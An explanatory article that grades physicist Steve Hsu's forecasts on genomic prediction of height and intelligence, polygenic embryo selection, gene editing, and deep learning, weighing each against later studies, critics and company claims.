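# How Steve Hsu's forecasts on Information Processing have held up

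## Steve Hsu, his blog, and the forecast that DNA would predict height and intelligence

Steve Hsu is a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University and a founder of several startups. Since the 2000s he has written a blog, Information Processing, on subjects including quantum field theory, genomics, artificial intelligence and China. Many of its posts contain forecasts, some precise enough to check. Hsu came to genetics late. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), a set of lecture notes, he recalled that as a student he had found the field too far from rigorous experiment. He changed his mind because reading DNA had become cheap. He worked with the Cognitive Genomics Laboratory of BGI, a Chinese sequencing company, and later co-founded Genomic Prediction, which tests IVF embryos. *From Genotype to Phenotype* (Raben, Lello and colleagues,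 2021), a review he co-authored, lists him as a shareholder and board member of Genomic Prediction, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

Each forecast is graded right, partly right, wrong or open. A forecast is right if the stated outcome happened by the stated date, partly right if a good part of it did, and wrong if the date passed without it. It stays open if the date is still ahead, if Hsu gave no date, or if he attached a condition that hasn't yet been met. If he also gave a date for meeting the condition, that date is graded separately. Grades are based on his wording at the time, regardless of what he wrote about the forecast later.

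A SNP is a position in the genome where people commonly differ by one DNA letter. A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, tests many SNPs for a statistical link with a trait. A polygenic score adds up the small estimated effects of many SNPs to predict the trait in a new person. Researchers report a score's accuracy as r, the correlation between predicted and actual values, or as r², the share of the variation that the score explains. An r of 0.65 means the score explains about 42 percent. SNP heritability is the share that common SNPs could explain if researchers knew all their effects exactly. It is the upper limit on r² for any score that adds up the effects of common SNPs, and much of the later argument about intelligence is about how high that limit is.

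### The million-genome forecast

Hsu's most precise forecast is in the 2014 notes, where he wrote of predicting intelligence and height from DNA, "I predict this will happen within the next 10 years." He had in mind a predictor that captured 0.6 or 0.7 of the variation, which would usually come within half a standard deviation of the true value (a few centimeters of height or 8 IQ points). He thought building it would take data on about a million people. He expected researchers to have that many within five years for height, which people can report themselves, and "perhaps within the next decade" for cognitive ability.

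The million comes from an argument that he had set out in an October 2013 blog post, *The human genome as a compressed sensor*. Write the trait as

y = Ax + noise

where y lists the heights (or test scores) of n people, A is a table with a row for each person and a column for each of p SNPs, and x lists the unknown effects of those SNPs. The noise covers environment and any interaction between genes. With a million SNPs and a few hundred thousand people, the unknowns outnumber the equations, and endlessly many sets of effects fit the data equally well. Traditional statistics would ask for more people than SNPs.

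Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, gets by with fewer by assuming that most of the effects are zero. The version Hsu used, L1-penalized regression or LASSO, looks for the x that minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute effects. Every nonzero effect adds to the penalty, so the method drops a SNP altogether unless it improves the fit by enough. Mathematicians had proved that for suitable tables A this recovers the true effects once

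n > C · s · log p

where s is the number of SNPs that have any effect and C is a constant. The total number of SNPs hardly matters, since it enters only through its logarithm. The number that do something matters a great deal. Recovery also arrives rather suddenly as n grows, and Hsu, a physicist, called this a phase transition.

Those theorems apply to random tables of numbers, but genomes are not random, because people inherit neighboring SNPs together. Vattikuti and colleagues (2013), including Hsu, therefore simulated traits using real human genotypes. They found a sharp transition when genes completely determined the trait, and a more gradual one at lower heritabilities. At a heritability of 0.5, they needed about thirty people for every SNP with an effect, which puts C · log p near 30 for a million SNPs. A trait affected by 10,000 SNPs would then require about 300,000 people.

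The estimate of 10,000 variants was the least certain number in this calculation. Hsu's group had compared pairs of people from a sample of several thousand and found roughly 40 extra SNP differences for each standard deviation by which a pair differed in height or cognitive ability. If all the variants have equal effects and the rarer letter has a frequency of 0.1 to 0.2, that implies 40² divided by 0.1 to 0.2, or about 8,000 to 16,000 variants. But the random fluctuation in the measurement was 50 to 100 SNPs, larger than the signal, so Hsu read the result as an upper bound.

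In *Phase Transitions and Genomic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, Hsu (2017) explained that he used a million rather than 300,000 because there might be more than 10,000 variants, the SNP heritability of cognitive ability might be below 0.5, the tests are noisy, and a million "is a nice round figure." He chose this safety margin of about threefold by judgment.

The 2014 target has another problem. If SNP heritability is 0.5, a perfect additive score explains only half the variation, so a larger sample cannot raise it to 0.6 or 0.7. The rest would have to come from rare variants that SNP chips miss or from interactions between genes. The notes describe a way to recover interactions. In one simulated example, genes accounted for 0.7 of the variation, with over a third of that due to interactions, and the method recovered all but about 0.1 using roughly 100 people per variant, which is again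 a million people for 10,000 variants. But Raben and colleagues, reviewing the evidence seven years later, concluded that additive models capture much and perhaps nearly all of the SNP heritability of many traits, which gives no sign that interactions would add much.

### Height

Hsu was soon able to test his forecast for height. In 2017 UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers, released its genotypes, and his team ran LASSO on them. *Accurate Genomic Prediction of Human Height* (Lello, Avery, Tellier and colleagues, 2018) reported a correlation of about 0.65 between predicted and actual height in people kept out of the training data. The predictor used about 20,000 SNPs and explained about 40 percent of the variation in height, close to the estimated SNP heritability.

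Others got the same result with their own software. *Efficient Implementation of Penalized Regression for Genetic Risk Prediction* gives correlations of 0.656 for women and 0.657 for men, after training on 350,000 people in the same database and testing on 24,000 more. But that predictor kept about 116,000 SNPs, nearly six times as many as Hsu's, so the number of SNPs a LASSO predictor keeps is evidently a poor estimate of how many variants affect height. Better support for the figure of 10,000 came in 2020, when a GWAS of roughly 4 million people by GIANT, an international consortium, found about 10,000 SNPs individually significant for height. The resulting predictor explained about as much variation as Hsu's, according to Raben and colleagues. Using ten times as many people added little accuracy, as expected of a predictor already near its maximum accuracy.

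Raben and colleagues write that Hsu made the height estimate in 2012 and that it "came true." They cite a paper published in 2015, so the October 2013 post is the safer date. Even so, Hsu had published the method and the approximate sample size four years before the data existed, and the predictor reached the expected ceiling at about that size. The forecast was right as worded in 2013. The more ambitious 2014 version was only partly right, because the predictor captured 40 percent of the variation, well short of 60 or 70, though it did so well before the deadline.

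The 2018 paper's statement that most people come within "a few centimeters" of their predicted height holds up on a generous reading of "few." Within each sex, height has a standard deviation of about 6.5 to 7 cm. With r = 0.65, the errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.65²), or 0.76, times that, which is about 5 cm. *A fast and scalable framework for large-scale and ultrahigh-dimensional sparse regression* (Qian et al., 2020) reports 5.05 cm in its own UK Biobank test. Roughly half of people therefore fall within 3.5 cm of their prediction, and two thirds within 5 cm. Guessing the average height for a person's sex gives an error of 6.5 to 7 cm on the same measure, so using DNA reduces the error by about a quarter.

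The 2021 review goes further and puts the standard deviation of the error at about 3 cm, which is incompatible with r = 0.65. An error that small would require a score that explained around 80 percent of the variation in height, double what the predictor achieved and above most estimates of height's entire heritability.

The score also predicts height differences within families. Siblings share their parents and most of their upbringing, so a score that can predict which of them is taller is probably picking up effects of their own DNA. Raben and colleagues report that when two brothers differ by two inches or more, the score picks the taller one about 80 percent of the time, nearly as well as it does for strangers.

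The height result encouraged Hsu to generalize. In *From sequence to centimeters*, a Genes to Genomes write-up of the 2018 paper, he predicted that similar accuracy could extend to most traits in as little as five years, given enough data. The five-year suggestion was wrong, though he hedged it with "could" and "as little as." In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist and professor at Harvard's medical school, cites a 2022 analysis of 813 traits in UK Biobank in which the average polygenic score explained 1.6 percent of the variation. Average SNP heritability was only 17 percent, so for the typical trait even a perfect score would be far less accurate than the one for height.

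### Cognitive ability

One part of Hsu's forecast about intelligence has held up well. He expected the trait to depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, which large samples would gradually reveal. When he wrote the 2014 notes, a study of about 126,000 people had found three SNPs linked to years of schooling. By July 2018 the Social Science Genetic Association Consortium had studied 1.1 million people and found 1,271, as he reported in *SSGAC EA3* (2018). A later study of about 3 million raised the count to 3,952. Hsu was right that geneticists could make progress on traits this complex, which skeptics had doubted they ever could.

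The scores' accuracy is still limited. The 2018 education score had a correlation of about 0.35 with years of schooling, and scores from the same project explained 7 to 10 percent of the variation in cognitive performance. Increasing the sample from 1.1 million people to 3 million raised the share of variation in schooling that the score explained from 11–13 percent to 12–16 percent. *Missing Heritability*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that predictive power rose from 2 percent to 10 percent in 2018 and 14 percent in 2022, and that researchers expected larger samples to raise it to 40 percent but reached only about 17 percent.

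A million people had now taken part in a study of this kind, and no predictor of the promised accuracy had appeared. Hsu argued in 2018 that this didn't refute his forecast, for two reasons. The consortium had combined summary statistics from many separate cohorts, but LASSO needs the full table of individual genotypes. The trait studied was also years of schooling, which depends on much besides ability.

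This defense is fair, because the forecast was conditional on a million genotypes paired with measurements of cognitive ability, and no published study has had that many. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* notes that the education sample is more than ten times larger than the intelligence sample, which puts the intelligence sample below about 300,000. UK Biobank, the largest single source, has usable results from its main reasoning test for about 182,000 people. The test has thirteen questions and takes a few minutes, and the scores of people who take it twice correlate at only 0.61.

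Hsu expected the data within about a decade and the predictor by August 2024, and he was wrong about both dates. His forecast that a million good records would yield a good predictor has not been tested. His reasoning about statistics was sounder than his guess about institutions. In 2014 he estimated that one very rich donor could pay for the genotyping with less than $100 million, but the data he needed still do not exist in one place.

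The best result so far comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (April 2026), by scientists at Herasight, an embryo-screening company. The score they describe explains 16.4 percent of the variation in the UK Biobank reasoning test (r = 0.41). Dividing r by the square root of 0.61 to correct for the test's unreliability gives a correlation of 0.52 with underlying ability. When they compare siblings, the correlation is 0.36 before correction and 0.46 after. Adding a second group, American children who took a longer set of tests, gives a combined within-family correlation of about 0.45, which is the figure to compare with Hsu's forecasts. Even a correlation of 0.52 leaves a typical error of about 13 IQ points, compared with 15 for guessing that everyone is average and 8 for the predictor Hsu described in 2014.

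The size of that advance calls for some caution because the company withheld the details of how it built the score, citing commercial reasons. One of three reviewers recommended rejection because of the missing details, and the journal's editor acknowledged that outsiders cannot verify the variance figures. But the scientists reran their validation with a second score built mainly from published data, and report that their conclusions about siblings and test reliability also hold for that score.

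### The ceiling and the sibling tests

Gusev argues that genetic scores for IQ are weak now and have little room to improve. Citing work up to 2024, he wrote that a score trained directly on IQ explained just under 3 percent of the variation, and one taken from education research about 6 percent. He expected accuracy to stay there for some time. The Herasight result of 16.4 percent, if it stands, already exceeds those figures, but it is still below the ceiling he estimated. He puts the SNP heritability of IQ at about 19 percent, which limits r to 0.44.

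James Lee, the 2018 education study's lead author, had suggested that its score might be nearing a limit of r around 0.4. Hsu (2018) replied that the limit for actual cognitive ability was well above that, and that with enough data r could "eventually" reach 0.6 or even 0.7. This forecast is more modest than his 2014 one, despite the similar numbers. A correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 accounts for 36 to 49 percent of the variation, whereas he had earlier written of 60 or 70 percent and given a date.

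Much of the disagreement between Gusev and Hsu is about how to treat an unreliable test. Gusev notes that a person's IQ score changes by about 8 points between tests taken a month apart, more than the 6.5 points he attributes to a perfect SNP score, and he takes this as a measure of how little DNA can tell us about IQ. The Herasight scientists draw the opposite conclusion, because random error in a test adds variation that genes can't explain and so lowers the apparent heritability. They correct an observed SNP heritability of about 0.22 for this error and suggest that the true figure may exceed 0.35, which would allow a correlation (r) of about 0.6. The correction is standard and seems appropriate here, since Hsu's forecast was about ability rather than performance on thirteen questions.

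Gusev's other objection is harder to answer with a better test. A child inherits DNA from parents who also provide the home, the school district and the money. A variant that helped the parents get an education will therefore correlate with the child's results even if it has no effect in the child. People also tend to marry others with similar schooling, which creates correlations between variants that have no biological connection. A score includes all of these effects and still predicts well among unrelated people.

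The effect is large for education. In a UC Davis article, Emily Merchant writes that polygenic scores explain about 15 percent of the variation among unrelated white Americans and about 5 percent among siblings. Gusev cites a sibling study that estimates direct effects at no more than 4 percent for education and 14 percent for IQ. According to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, the evidence of such family-level influences is strongest for cognitive and educational traits. Height scores keep most of their predictive power within families. Hsu's best success, predicting height, was therefore largely free of this problem, but the education studies he welcomed in 2018 were highly vulnerable to it.

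The sibling results for IQ are better than those for education. The Herasight scientists left educational attainment out of their score because it predicts poorly within families. Their score kept 88 percent of its strength among British siblings and 96 percent among the American children, though the second estimate is imprecise. They acknowledge that another group recently found a larger drop in a different dataset. Their uncorrected sibling correlation of 0.36 means the score explains about 13 percent of the variation. If the 14 percent ceiling Gusev cites is accurate, the score can barely improve on that test.

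The forecast also holds less well for some ancestries, and Hsu made no exception for them. Gusev cites a score that explained 2.6 percent of the variation in IQ among British people and about 0.6 percent or less among people from Poland, China and Nigeria. The 2026 score had a smaller drop, but its effect size in African Americans was still only two thirds as large, which means it explained less than half as much of the variation.

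Hsu's 2018 forecast of r between 0.6 and 0.7 is still open because he set no date. The lower end looks possible for people of European descent, given better tests and far more of them. Recent whole-genome estimates, which include rarer variants, put the genetic share of variance at 33 to 40 percent, and 40 percent would allow an r of up to 0.63, the square root of 0.40. An r of 0.7 would require 49 percent, which is above those estimates, and his 2014 figure of 60 or 70 percent is even further above them.

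## Forecasts about embryo selection and genetic enhancement

Couples who go through IVF often have several viable embryos and must choose which to implant. Hsu told LeMieux, who interviewed him for the trade magazine GEN, that he had always seen making this choice as one of the best and earliest uses of DNA prediction. He made three forecasts: that clinics would be able to rank embryos by likely intelligence, that parents would be able to use such rankings and would do so, and that people far more intelligent than anyone alive would eventually follow.

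He set out all three in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014), an essay for the science magazine Nautilus. Parents choosing among "10 or so" embryos could raise their child's IQ by 15 points or more. Laboratories could already read an embryo's DNA, so only a good predictor was missing, and he thought the data for one would probably be available "in the next 10 years or so." The procedures would cost less than tuition at many private kindergartens. The rich would use them first, but he believed many countries would eventually legalize human genetic engineering and even offer it through their national health systems.

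Hsu (2018), in *Institute for Advanced Study*, announced a January talk on how genomic prediction would affect embryo selection and gene editing "in the coming decade," but gave no forecast that could be graded. That July, Hsu (2018), in *Genomic Prediction: A Hypothetical*, described a doctor whose patients have two healthy embryos, one with an education score in the lowest fifth of the population and one in the highest fifth, and asked whether the doctor should tell the parents. He added that "in the very near future" the question would no longer be hypothetical. Devlin (2019), in *IVF couples could be able to choose the 'smartest' embryo*, reported his prediction that couples could have that option within ten years, and that it would soon be feasible to rank embryos reliably by potential IQ.

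None of these statements gives a share of IVF births or a year for routine use. The closest is in Hsu (2019), *Manifold Podcast #22 Jamie Metzl on Hacking Darwin*, where his episode summary describes embryo screening becoming "commonplace" over the coming decade. That forecast belongs at least as much to his guest, the futurist Jamie Metzl, as to Hsu.

### How much selection can add

Simple arithmetic is enough to check the 15-point figure. The expected gain from implanting the highest-scoring of n embryos, compared with picking one at random, is

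gain = i × r × σ / √2

where σ is the standard deviation of IQ (15 points) and r is the score's correlation with intelligence. Across the population, predicted IQs have a standard deviation of r × σ. Embryos from one couple differ less, because siblings have only half the genetic variance of unrelated people, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains, and halving the variance divides the standard deviation by √2. The last term, i, is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

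With r = 0.45, choosing the best of two embryos adds about 2.7 IQ points on average, the best of five about 5.5, and the best of ten about 7.3. Herasight's figure of 0.45 comes from comparing siblings, so it needs no further discount for family effects, but a score tested only on unrelated people would need one. Any estimate needs a discount for embryos that don't lead to a birth. If the best of five fails to implant, the second best is only about 2.4 points above average. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* reports that accuracy generally falls in proportion to a couple's genetic distance from the people whose data trained the score.

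To gain 15 points from ten embryos, the predictor's correlation with IQ (r) would have to be about 0.92, enough to explain 85 percent of the variation in IQ. Hsu forecast a predictor with a typical error of half a standard deviation, which has an r of 0.87 and would add about 14 points. His mistake was therefore almost entirely about the predictor, and his reasoning about selection was sound.

The 15-point forecast is still open because it was conditional on that predictor, although the decade Hsu allowed for the data has passed. It now looks very unlikely. If genes account for at most 40 percent of the variation, as recent whole-genome estimates suggest, a perfect polygenic score would add about 10 points. The writer Gwern Branwen extended Hsu's analysis in *Embryo selection* and estimated that selection could add at most 9 points using common SNPs, and about 3 using the best polygenic score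 available in 2016.

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, published a model with a number close to Hsu's, an expected spread of 14.3 IQ points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that, by the company's own method, the best embryo's advantage over an average one is 7.2 points. Nucleus says its score explains about 19 percent of the variation within families, and the formula gives nearly the same gain for a score that accurate.

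The two-embryo puzzle also exaggerates the choice most parents would face. If siblings' scores correlate at 0.5, only about one in sixty pairs of embryos will have one embryo in the bottom fifth and the other in the top fifth. Hsu suggested making the contrast starker by putting one embryo in the bottom 1 percent and the other in the top 1 percent. Such a pair would occur about once in several million.

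He took the contrast from a study of unrelated people, in which those in the top fifth on the education score were about five times as likely to finish college as those in the bottom fifth. The score predicts schooling much less well among siblings. According to UC Davis, a 2021 study in the New England Journal of Medicine found no statistically significant difference in expected schooling between embryos selected for it and embryos picked at random from the same parents.

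### From forecast to product

When Hsu wrote in July 2018 that the doctor's question would soon be real, he was a founder of Genomic Prediction, the company that would make it real. *Eugenics 2.0*, an early profile in MIT Technology Review, reported that the company would test only for diseases. *A new test can predict IVF embryos' risk*, in New Scientist, reported that by November 2018 it was in talks with clinics about tests that would also pick out embryos likely to have a "mental disability." In May 2019, Devlin reported that it was offering a test for abnormally low IQ. Hsu's forecast was right, though he was partly predicting his own company's plans.

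He also told New Scientist that people would demand selection for high IQ: "If we don't do it, some other company will." He was right about this too. Genomic Prediction announced the first polygenically selected baby in 2021, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. But the company and its main early rival, Orchid, focused on disease. *Transhumanism, genetic engineering, and the biological basis of intelligence* summarizes a 2022 interview in which Hsu blamed stigma and a shortage of data for the lack of selection for intelligence.

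Nucleus ended that absence in June 2025, when it began selling embryo scores for IQ and height alongside disease risks, with Genomic Prediction as its launch partner. Herasight, which also scores embryos for intelligence, dates to 2023, according to Soufi's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Hsu had told the Guardian that parents would have this option within ten years, and they had it after six.

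Ranking does not yet appear reliable. With a correlation of 0.45 between score and intelligence among siblings, the higher-scoring of two siblings is the more intelligent in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. On September 11, 2026, the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. It recommended that the company change or drop some of its claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The 2019 forecast is partly right so far, and the deadline for the rest is May 2029.

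Nucleus charges $5,999 for its test, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. That price fits Hsu's kindergarten comparison, but it doesn't include IVF, which costs up to $25,000 per cycle according to a company press release on Fitt Insider.

It is hard to tell how many parents use the scores. UnHerd reports that Nucleus has analyzed 120,000 embryos through its partnership with Genomic Prediction, but TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025) gives 120,000 as the number of couples Genomic Prediction has tested. Either way, it is a company figure, and Genomic Prediction also runs ordinary tests for chromosome errors and single-gene disorders, so the number is weak evidence of how many parents chose an embryo by polygenic score. In May, Michigan Public (2026) still described the practice as new and controversial and reported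 that only "a handful" of companies offered it.

Embryo screening would reach few families even if every IVF patient used it. IVF accounts for about 2 percent of US births, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hsu quoted in *Elizabeth Carr (first US IVF baby) and Genomic Prediction in WSJ* (2024). Potential demand is larger. In his notes for a 2023 podcast, Hsu cited a survey in Science in which about half of people under 35 said they would use embryo screening to enhance cognitive ability. He also wrote there that China's national health insurance now covers IVF, which is a step toward the public funding he forecast in 2014 but doesn't amount to paying for selection. Hsu gave no date for public funding, so that forecast is still open, as is his 2019 forecast that screening would become commonplace.

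Genomic Prediction has struggled in the market it helped create. BriefGlance's *Founder Returns to Helm of Controversial Gene-Screening Firm* found one funding round, of $4.5 million in 2019, and noted that a business database listed the company as defunct in March 2026. The listing was wrong or at least premature. In GlobeNewswire's *CORRECTION* (2026), published in May, the company disowned a product launch that another firm had announced in its name, and its co-founder Laurent Tellier has returned as CEO. It also faces a proposed class action, *Anderson et al v Genomic Prediction Inc et al*, over the marketing of its chromosome test. The alliance with Nucleus ended badly. According to Mentat, the screening firm that had helped Nucleus launch later sued Nucleus for stealing trade secrets.

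### The objections, and selection as insurance

US regulators have mostly left these companies alone. TBPN Digest reports that Nucleus avoids classification as a medical device by not recommending which embryo to implant and not presenting its trait scores as diagnoses. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) calls the field "dangerously underregulated."

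Professional societies have been more hostile. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that polygenic screening lacks enough evidence of safety and efficacy for clinics to offer it, and that selecting for traits such as intelligence and height is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) says that professional organizations call the companies' promises premature and reckless, while scientists are divided.

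Scientific American's article goes further and says that no peer-reviewed research supports such use. That claim has been harder to defend since April 2026, when Herasight's scientists published their sibling tests in a journal. But the parents of those siblings did not select embryos, so the tests cannot show how children turn out when parents choose them by score.

Hsu answers critics by comparing embryo selection to home insurance. In *The Future of Intelligence*, an October 2023 interview in The Latecomer, he argued that buying a thousand-dollar test would be perfectly rational even if it only removed the risk of very bad outcomes. He complained that many bioethicists don't understand this kind of insurance.

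The arithmetic supports this argument better than it supports the 15-point gain, because a small shift in an average can have a large effect at the extremes. On a normal curve, about 23 people in 1,000 have an IQ below 70. For a couple whose children would otherwise follow that curve, choosing the best of five embryos with r = 0.45 would reduce the risk to about 7 in 1,000. Each case avoided would cost about $65,000 at Hsu's price and about $390,000 at Nucleus's.

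Those estimates are optimistic because many serious intellectual disabilities come from chromosome errors or single mutations, which a polygenic score doesn't detect. The argument is also stronger for avoiding the worst outcomes than for picking the cleverest of several healthy embryos, the practice the societies object to most.

For disease, Hsu pointed in January 2022 to a study of Finnish and British data. By his reading, people in the worst tenth on a score for shorter lifespan lose about four more healthy years than the average person, and he took this to indicate what embryo selection could gain. But a randomly picked embryo has only a one in ten chance of being in that group, so avoiding it gains about 0.4 years on average, before any benefit from choosing well among the rest.

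### Pleiotropy, editing and enhanced humans

Another common worry is that selecting for intelligence might increase the risk of something else, because one genetic variant can affect several traits (pleiotropy). Hsu told The Latecomer that this was the most overblown concern among specialists, saying tests show that pleiotropy is "not that strong." Some later evidence supports his optimism about safety, though not quite for the reason he gave. According to a forum discussion of *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, higher intelligence scores were associated with fewer mental-health diagnoses. If the same variants are responsible for both, this is a helpful form of pleiotropy.

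Hsu acknowledged that parents face trade-offs even without pleiotropy. He imagined a billionaire with 300 frozen eggs and enough surrogate mothers, whose smartest embryo would still not be the best-looking one or the best leader. By the formula, if all 300 eggs became embryos and the billionaire cared only about IQ, selecting on a score with r = 0.45 would add only about 14 points. Selection in a single generation cannot produce the superhumans of the 2014 essay, but Hsu never said it could and expected them to come from editing.

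Hsu based his estimate of what editing might achieve on 10,000 variants affecting intelligence. Roughly 100 extra favorable variants, the square root of that number, would move a person up by one standard deviation. Someone with the favorable version of all 10,000 would then be about 100 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of more than 1,000. Hsu conceded that IQ might mean nothing at that level. The calculation also assumes that small effects continue to add up far outside the range anyone has observed. In support, he cited plant and animal breeding, which has moved some populations by as much as 30 standard deviations, less than a third of the change he estimated.

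In August 2015 he repeated the IQ figure of 1,000 in *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, also for Nautilus. He wrote that direct edits to embryos would eventually produce people beyond all historical figures in cognitive ability, and that "By 2050, this process will likely have begun." A few embryos edited for cognition by 2050 could fulfill that forecast, even if nobody had an IQ anywhere near 1,000.

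By 2023 Hsu was describing a serious obstacle to gene editing. For most traits, nobody knows exactly which variants are causal. A SNP can help predict height merely because it lies close to a variant that affects height and people inherit the two together. Embryo selection needs only that correlation, but editing has to change the causal variant itself. Hsu told The Latecomer that finding the causal variants was likely to take a long time because it would need a great deal of data. He also expected parents to have a limited "budget of edits," because editing tools sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place. By his 2014 numbers, an average variant is worth about 0.15 IQ points, so a 15-point gain would take a hundred correct edits.

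This is a change of emphasis from May 2022, when Hsu wrote that because so much genetic variation is additive, making many edits at once "will not be impossibly hard." Additivity means the effects of the right edits would sum, but it doesn't help identify those edits.

The 2015 essay also forecast that the gene-editing tool CRISPR would find uses in human reproduction, but gave no date. This happened in the narrowest sense in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Embryo editing still has no accepted medical use. Two American companies, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, launched in 2025 with plans to edit embryos to prevent serious disease, a more modest aim than raising intelligence. Both have already shut down, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics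 and Society. It is too early to judge the forecast for 2050.

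## Forecasts about deep learning and language models

Hsu's August 2015 Nautilus essay forecasting gene-edited humans also contains his fullest early statement about artificial intelligence. Experts had recently predicted in a poll that computers would reach human-level ability around 2050 and superhuman ability less than thirty years later. Hsu thought such confidence was "probably inflated." He compared it to the confidence of islanders who live among the wreckage of World War II aircraft and imagine they could make an aluminum propeller. He argued that people underestimate how hard it is to make an intelligent creature because they see such creatures all around them.

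Hsu described building an intelligent machine as a search for the right program in an effectively infinite space of possible programs. Evolution did this by brute force, with trillions of organisms competing over billions of years. Engineers cannot repeat that computation and have little idea where to look, so he argued that they need to understand what they are building. The best systems of 2015 were already deep neural networks, which are layers of simulated neurons whose connection strengths are set by training on examples. Hsu called work on them "an empirical black art." He wrote that a researcher might get lucky with a design she didn't understand, but "it is hard to imagine systematic improvements without deeper comprehension."

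Hsu expected machines to be much smarter by 2050, and thought ordinary people would come to accept them as everyday magic, like smartphones. But he expected enhanced humans to drive change for the next hundred years.

### Progress without understanding

Hsu was right to describe the problem as a search: training a network means finding values for its connections, or weights, that make it perform well. But he underestimated how efficient that search could be. Evolution works through random changes, keeping whatever survives, while a training algorithm calculates for all the weights at once whether raising or lowering each one would reduce the network's error, and adjusts them slightly to match.

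With millions of weights, this procedure rarely gets stuck in a local minimum, a poor solution that every small change makes worse. Some small change nearly always still helps. Many people in the 1980s and 1990s feared it would get stuck because they were picturing a landscape with two or three dimensions, where a valley can easily have walls on all sides. Hsu's May 2020 post, *David Silver on AlphaGo and AlphaZero (AI podcast)*, summarized an interview in which Silver, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, made this point. Hsu wrote that once that fear was gone, the remaining problem was more one of engineering than of theory, which is nearly the opposite of what he had argued in 2015.

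Hsu had already seen a striking example in October 2017, when *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) introduced a program that taught itself the board game Go. In a post also titled *AlphaGo Zero*, Hsu (2017) noted that the program started from random play, learned only from games against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated a human champion. It ran on just four of Google's specialized chips, and he credited "algorithms over data and compute." But Go is an unusually easy case for search because the rules are exact, a computer can play enormous numbers of games against itself, and every game has a clear result.

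General intelligence has no such scoreboard, so researchers used human writing instead. A large language model (LLM) is a deep network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, so any written sentence can serve as a test. Using human writing also let researchers skip most of the computation that Hsu thought evolution had needed, because the people who wrote the text already had intelligent brains and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Hsu said in his 2023 interview with The Latecomer that a model's first grasp of molecules, black holes or schadenfreude would come entirely from human thoughts.

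The rest was largely a matter of scale. Researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls along a fairly predictable curve,

L ≈ a · C^(−b)

where L is the average error, C is the amount of computation used in training, and a and b are constants that they can estimate from smaller models. The formula assumes that the model and its training data grow along with the computation. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation reduces L by about 11 percent.

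As error fell, models gained abilities that nobody had programmed. Gwern describes GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 with 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve SAT analogies. Its developers could build a larger model without knowing how it did these things.

This is the systematic improvement that Hsu found hard to imagine, so his forecast about method was wrong. He set no date, but a forecast that something won't happen is wrong once it happens. The curve gives no information about the machines' "detailed inner workings," which Hsu was worried about, though one could call it a form of comprehension because engineers can use it to decide how to spend their money.

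His doubt about timing is formally still open, since the experts' date was 2050, but it looks increasingly mistaken. In June 2017, in a post titled *Rise of the Machines*, he shared a newer survey of AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The 352 respondents, 21 percent of those contacted, expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024. Such forecasts seemed bold at the time.

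By late 2025 AI was helping leading researchers with their work. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had credited GPT-5 with a student-level insight in a recent proof. The mathematician Tim Gowers had written that LLMs now saved him more time than they wasted. Oppenheim noted that about a year earlier AI couldn't count the R's in "strawberry."

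He also found that the models were poor at judging independently whether a paper was correct or interesting, so they were then far from matching human ability in every area. But with more than two decades left, 2050 looks more likely to be too late than too early.

### Whether anyone can understand the networks

In July 2018, after returning from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Hsu wrote that "a theoretical understanding of Deep Learning may emerge in the next few years." He guessed that deep learning might work well on data built up in levels, where only a few features matter at each level. Atoms form molecules and molecules form cells, much as words form sentences. A network's first layers would pick out simple features, and later layers would pick out combinations of them. If so, the mathematics of sparse signals, which he had used to estimate how many genomes a height predictor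 would need, might also explain how networks learn.

More than eight years later, there is no such theory. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much text a model must read before it can prove theorems. The scaling curve predicts average error but not when a particular skill will appear, and researchers found it by measurement rather than deriving it from theory. The 2018 forecast was wrong, although "may" made it a weak one. Its failure also adds to the evidence against his 2015 argument, because progress sped up without the theory.

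In the notes for *Manifold Episode #16* (August 2019), a podcast interview with the OpenAI researcher John Schulman, Hsu asked whether GPT-2 implied that networks trained on human text could encode "common sense" knowledge about the world, and whether such models cast doubt on sixty years of linguistics. These questions can't be graded as forecasts, but he was taking language models seriously nine months before GPT-3.

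In 2023 Hsu told The Latecomer that training a language model produces a map between human language and the space of concepts in which people think, which has only about 10,000 dimensions. He thought a model that had read everything humans had written would understand what people like and dislike, though it might not care.

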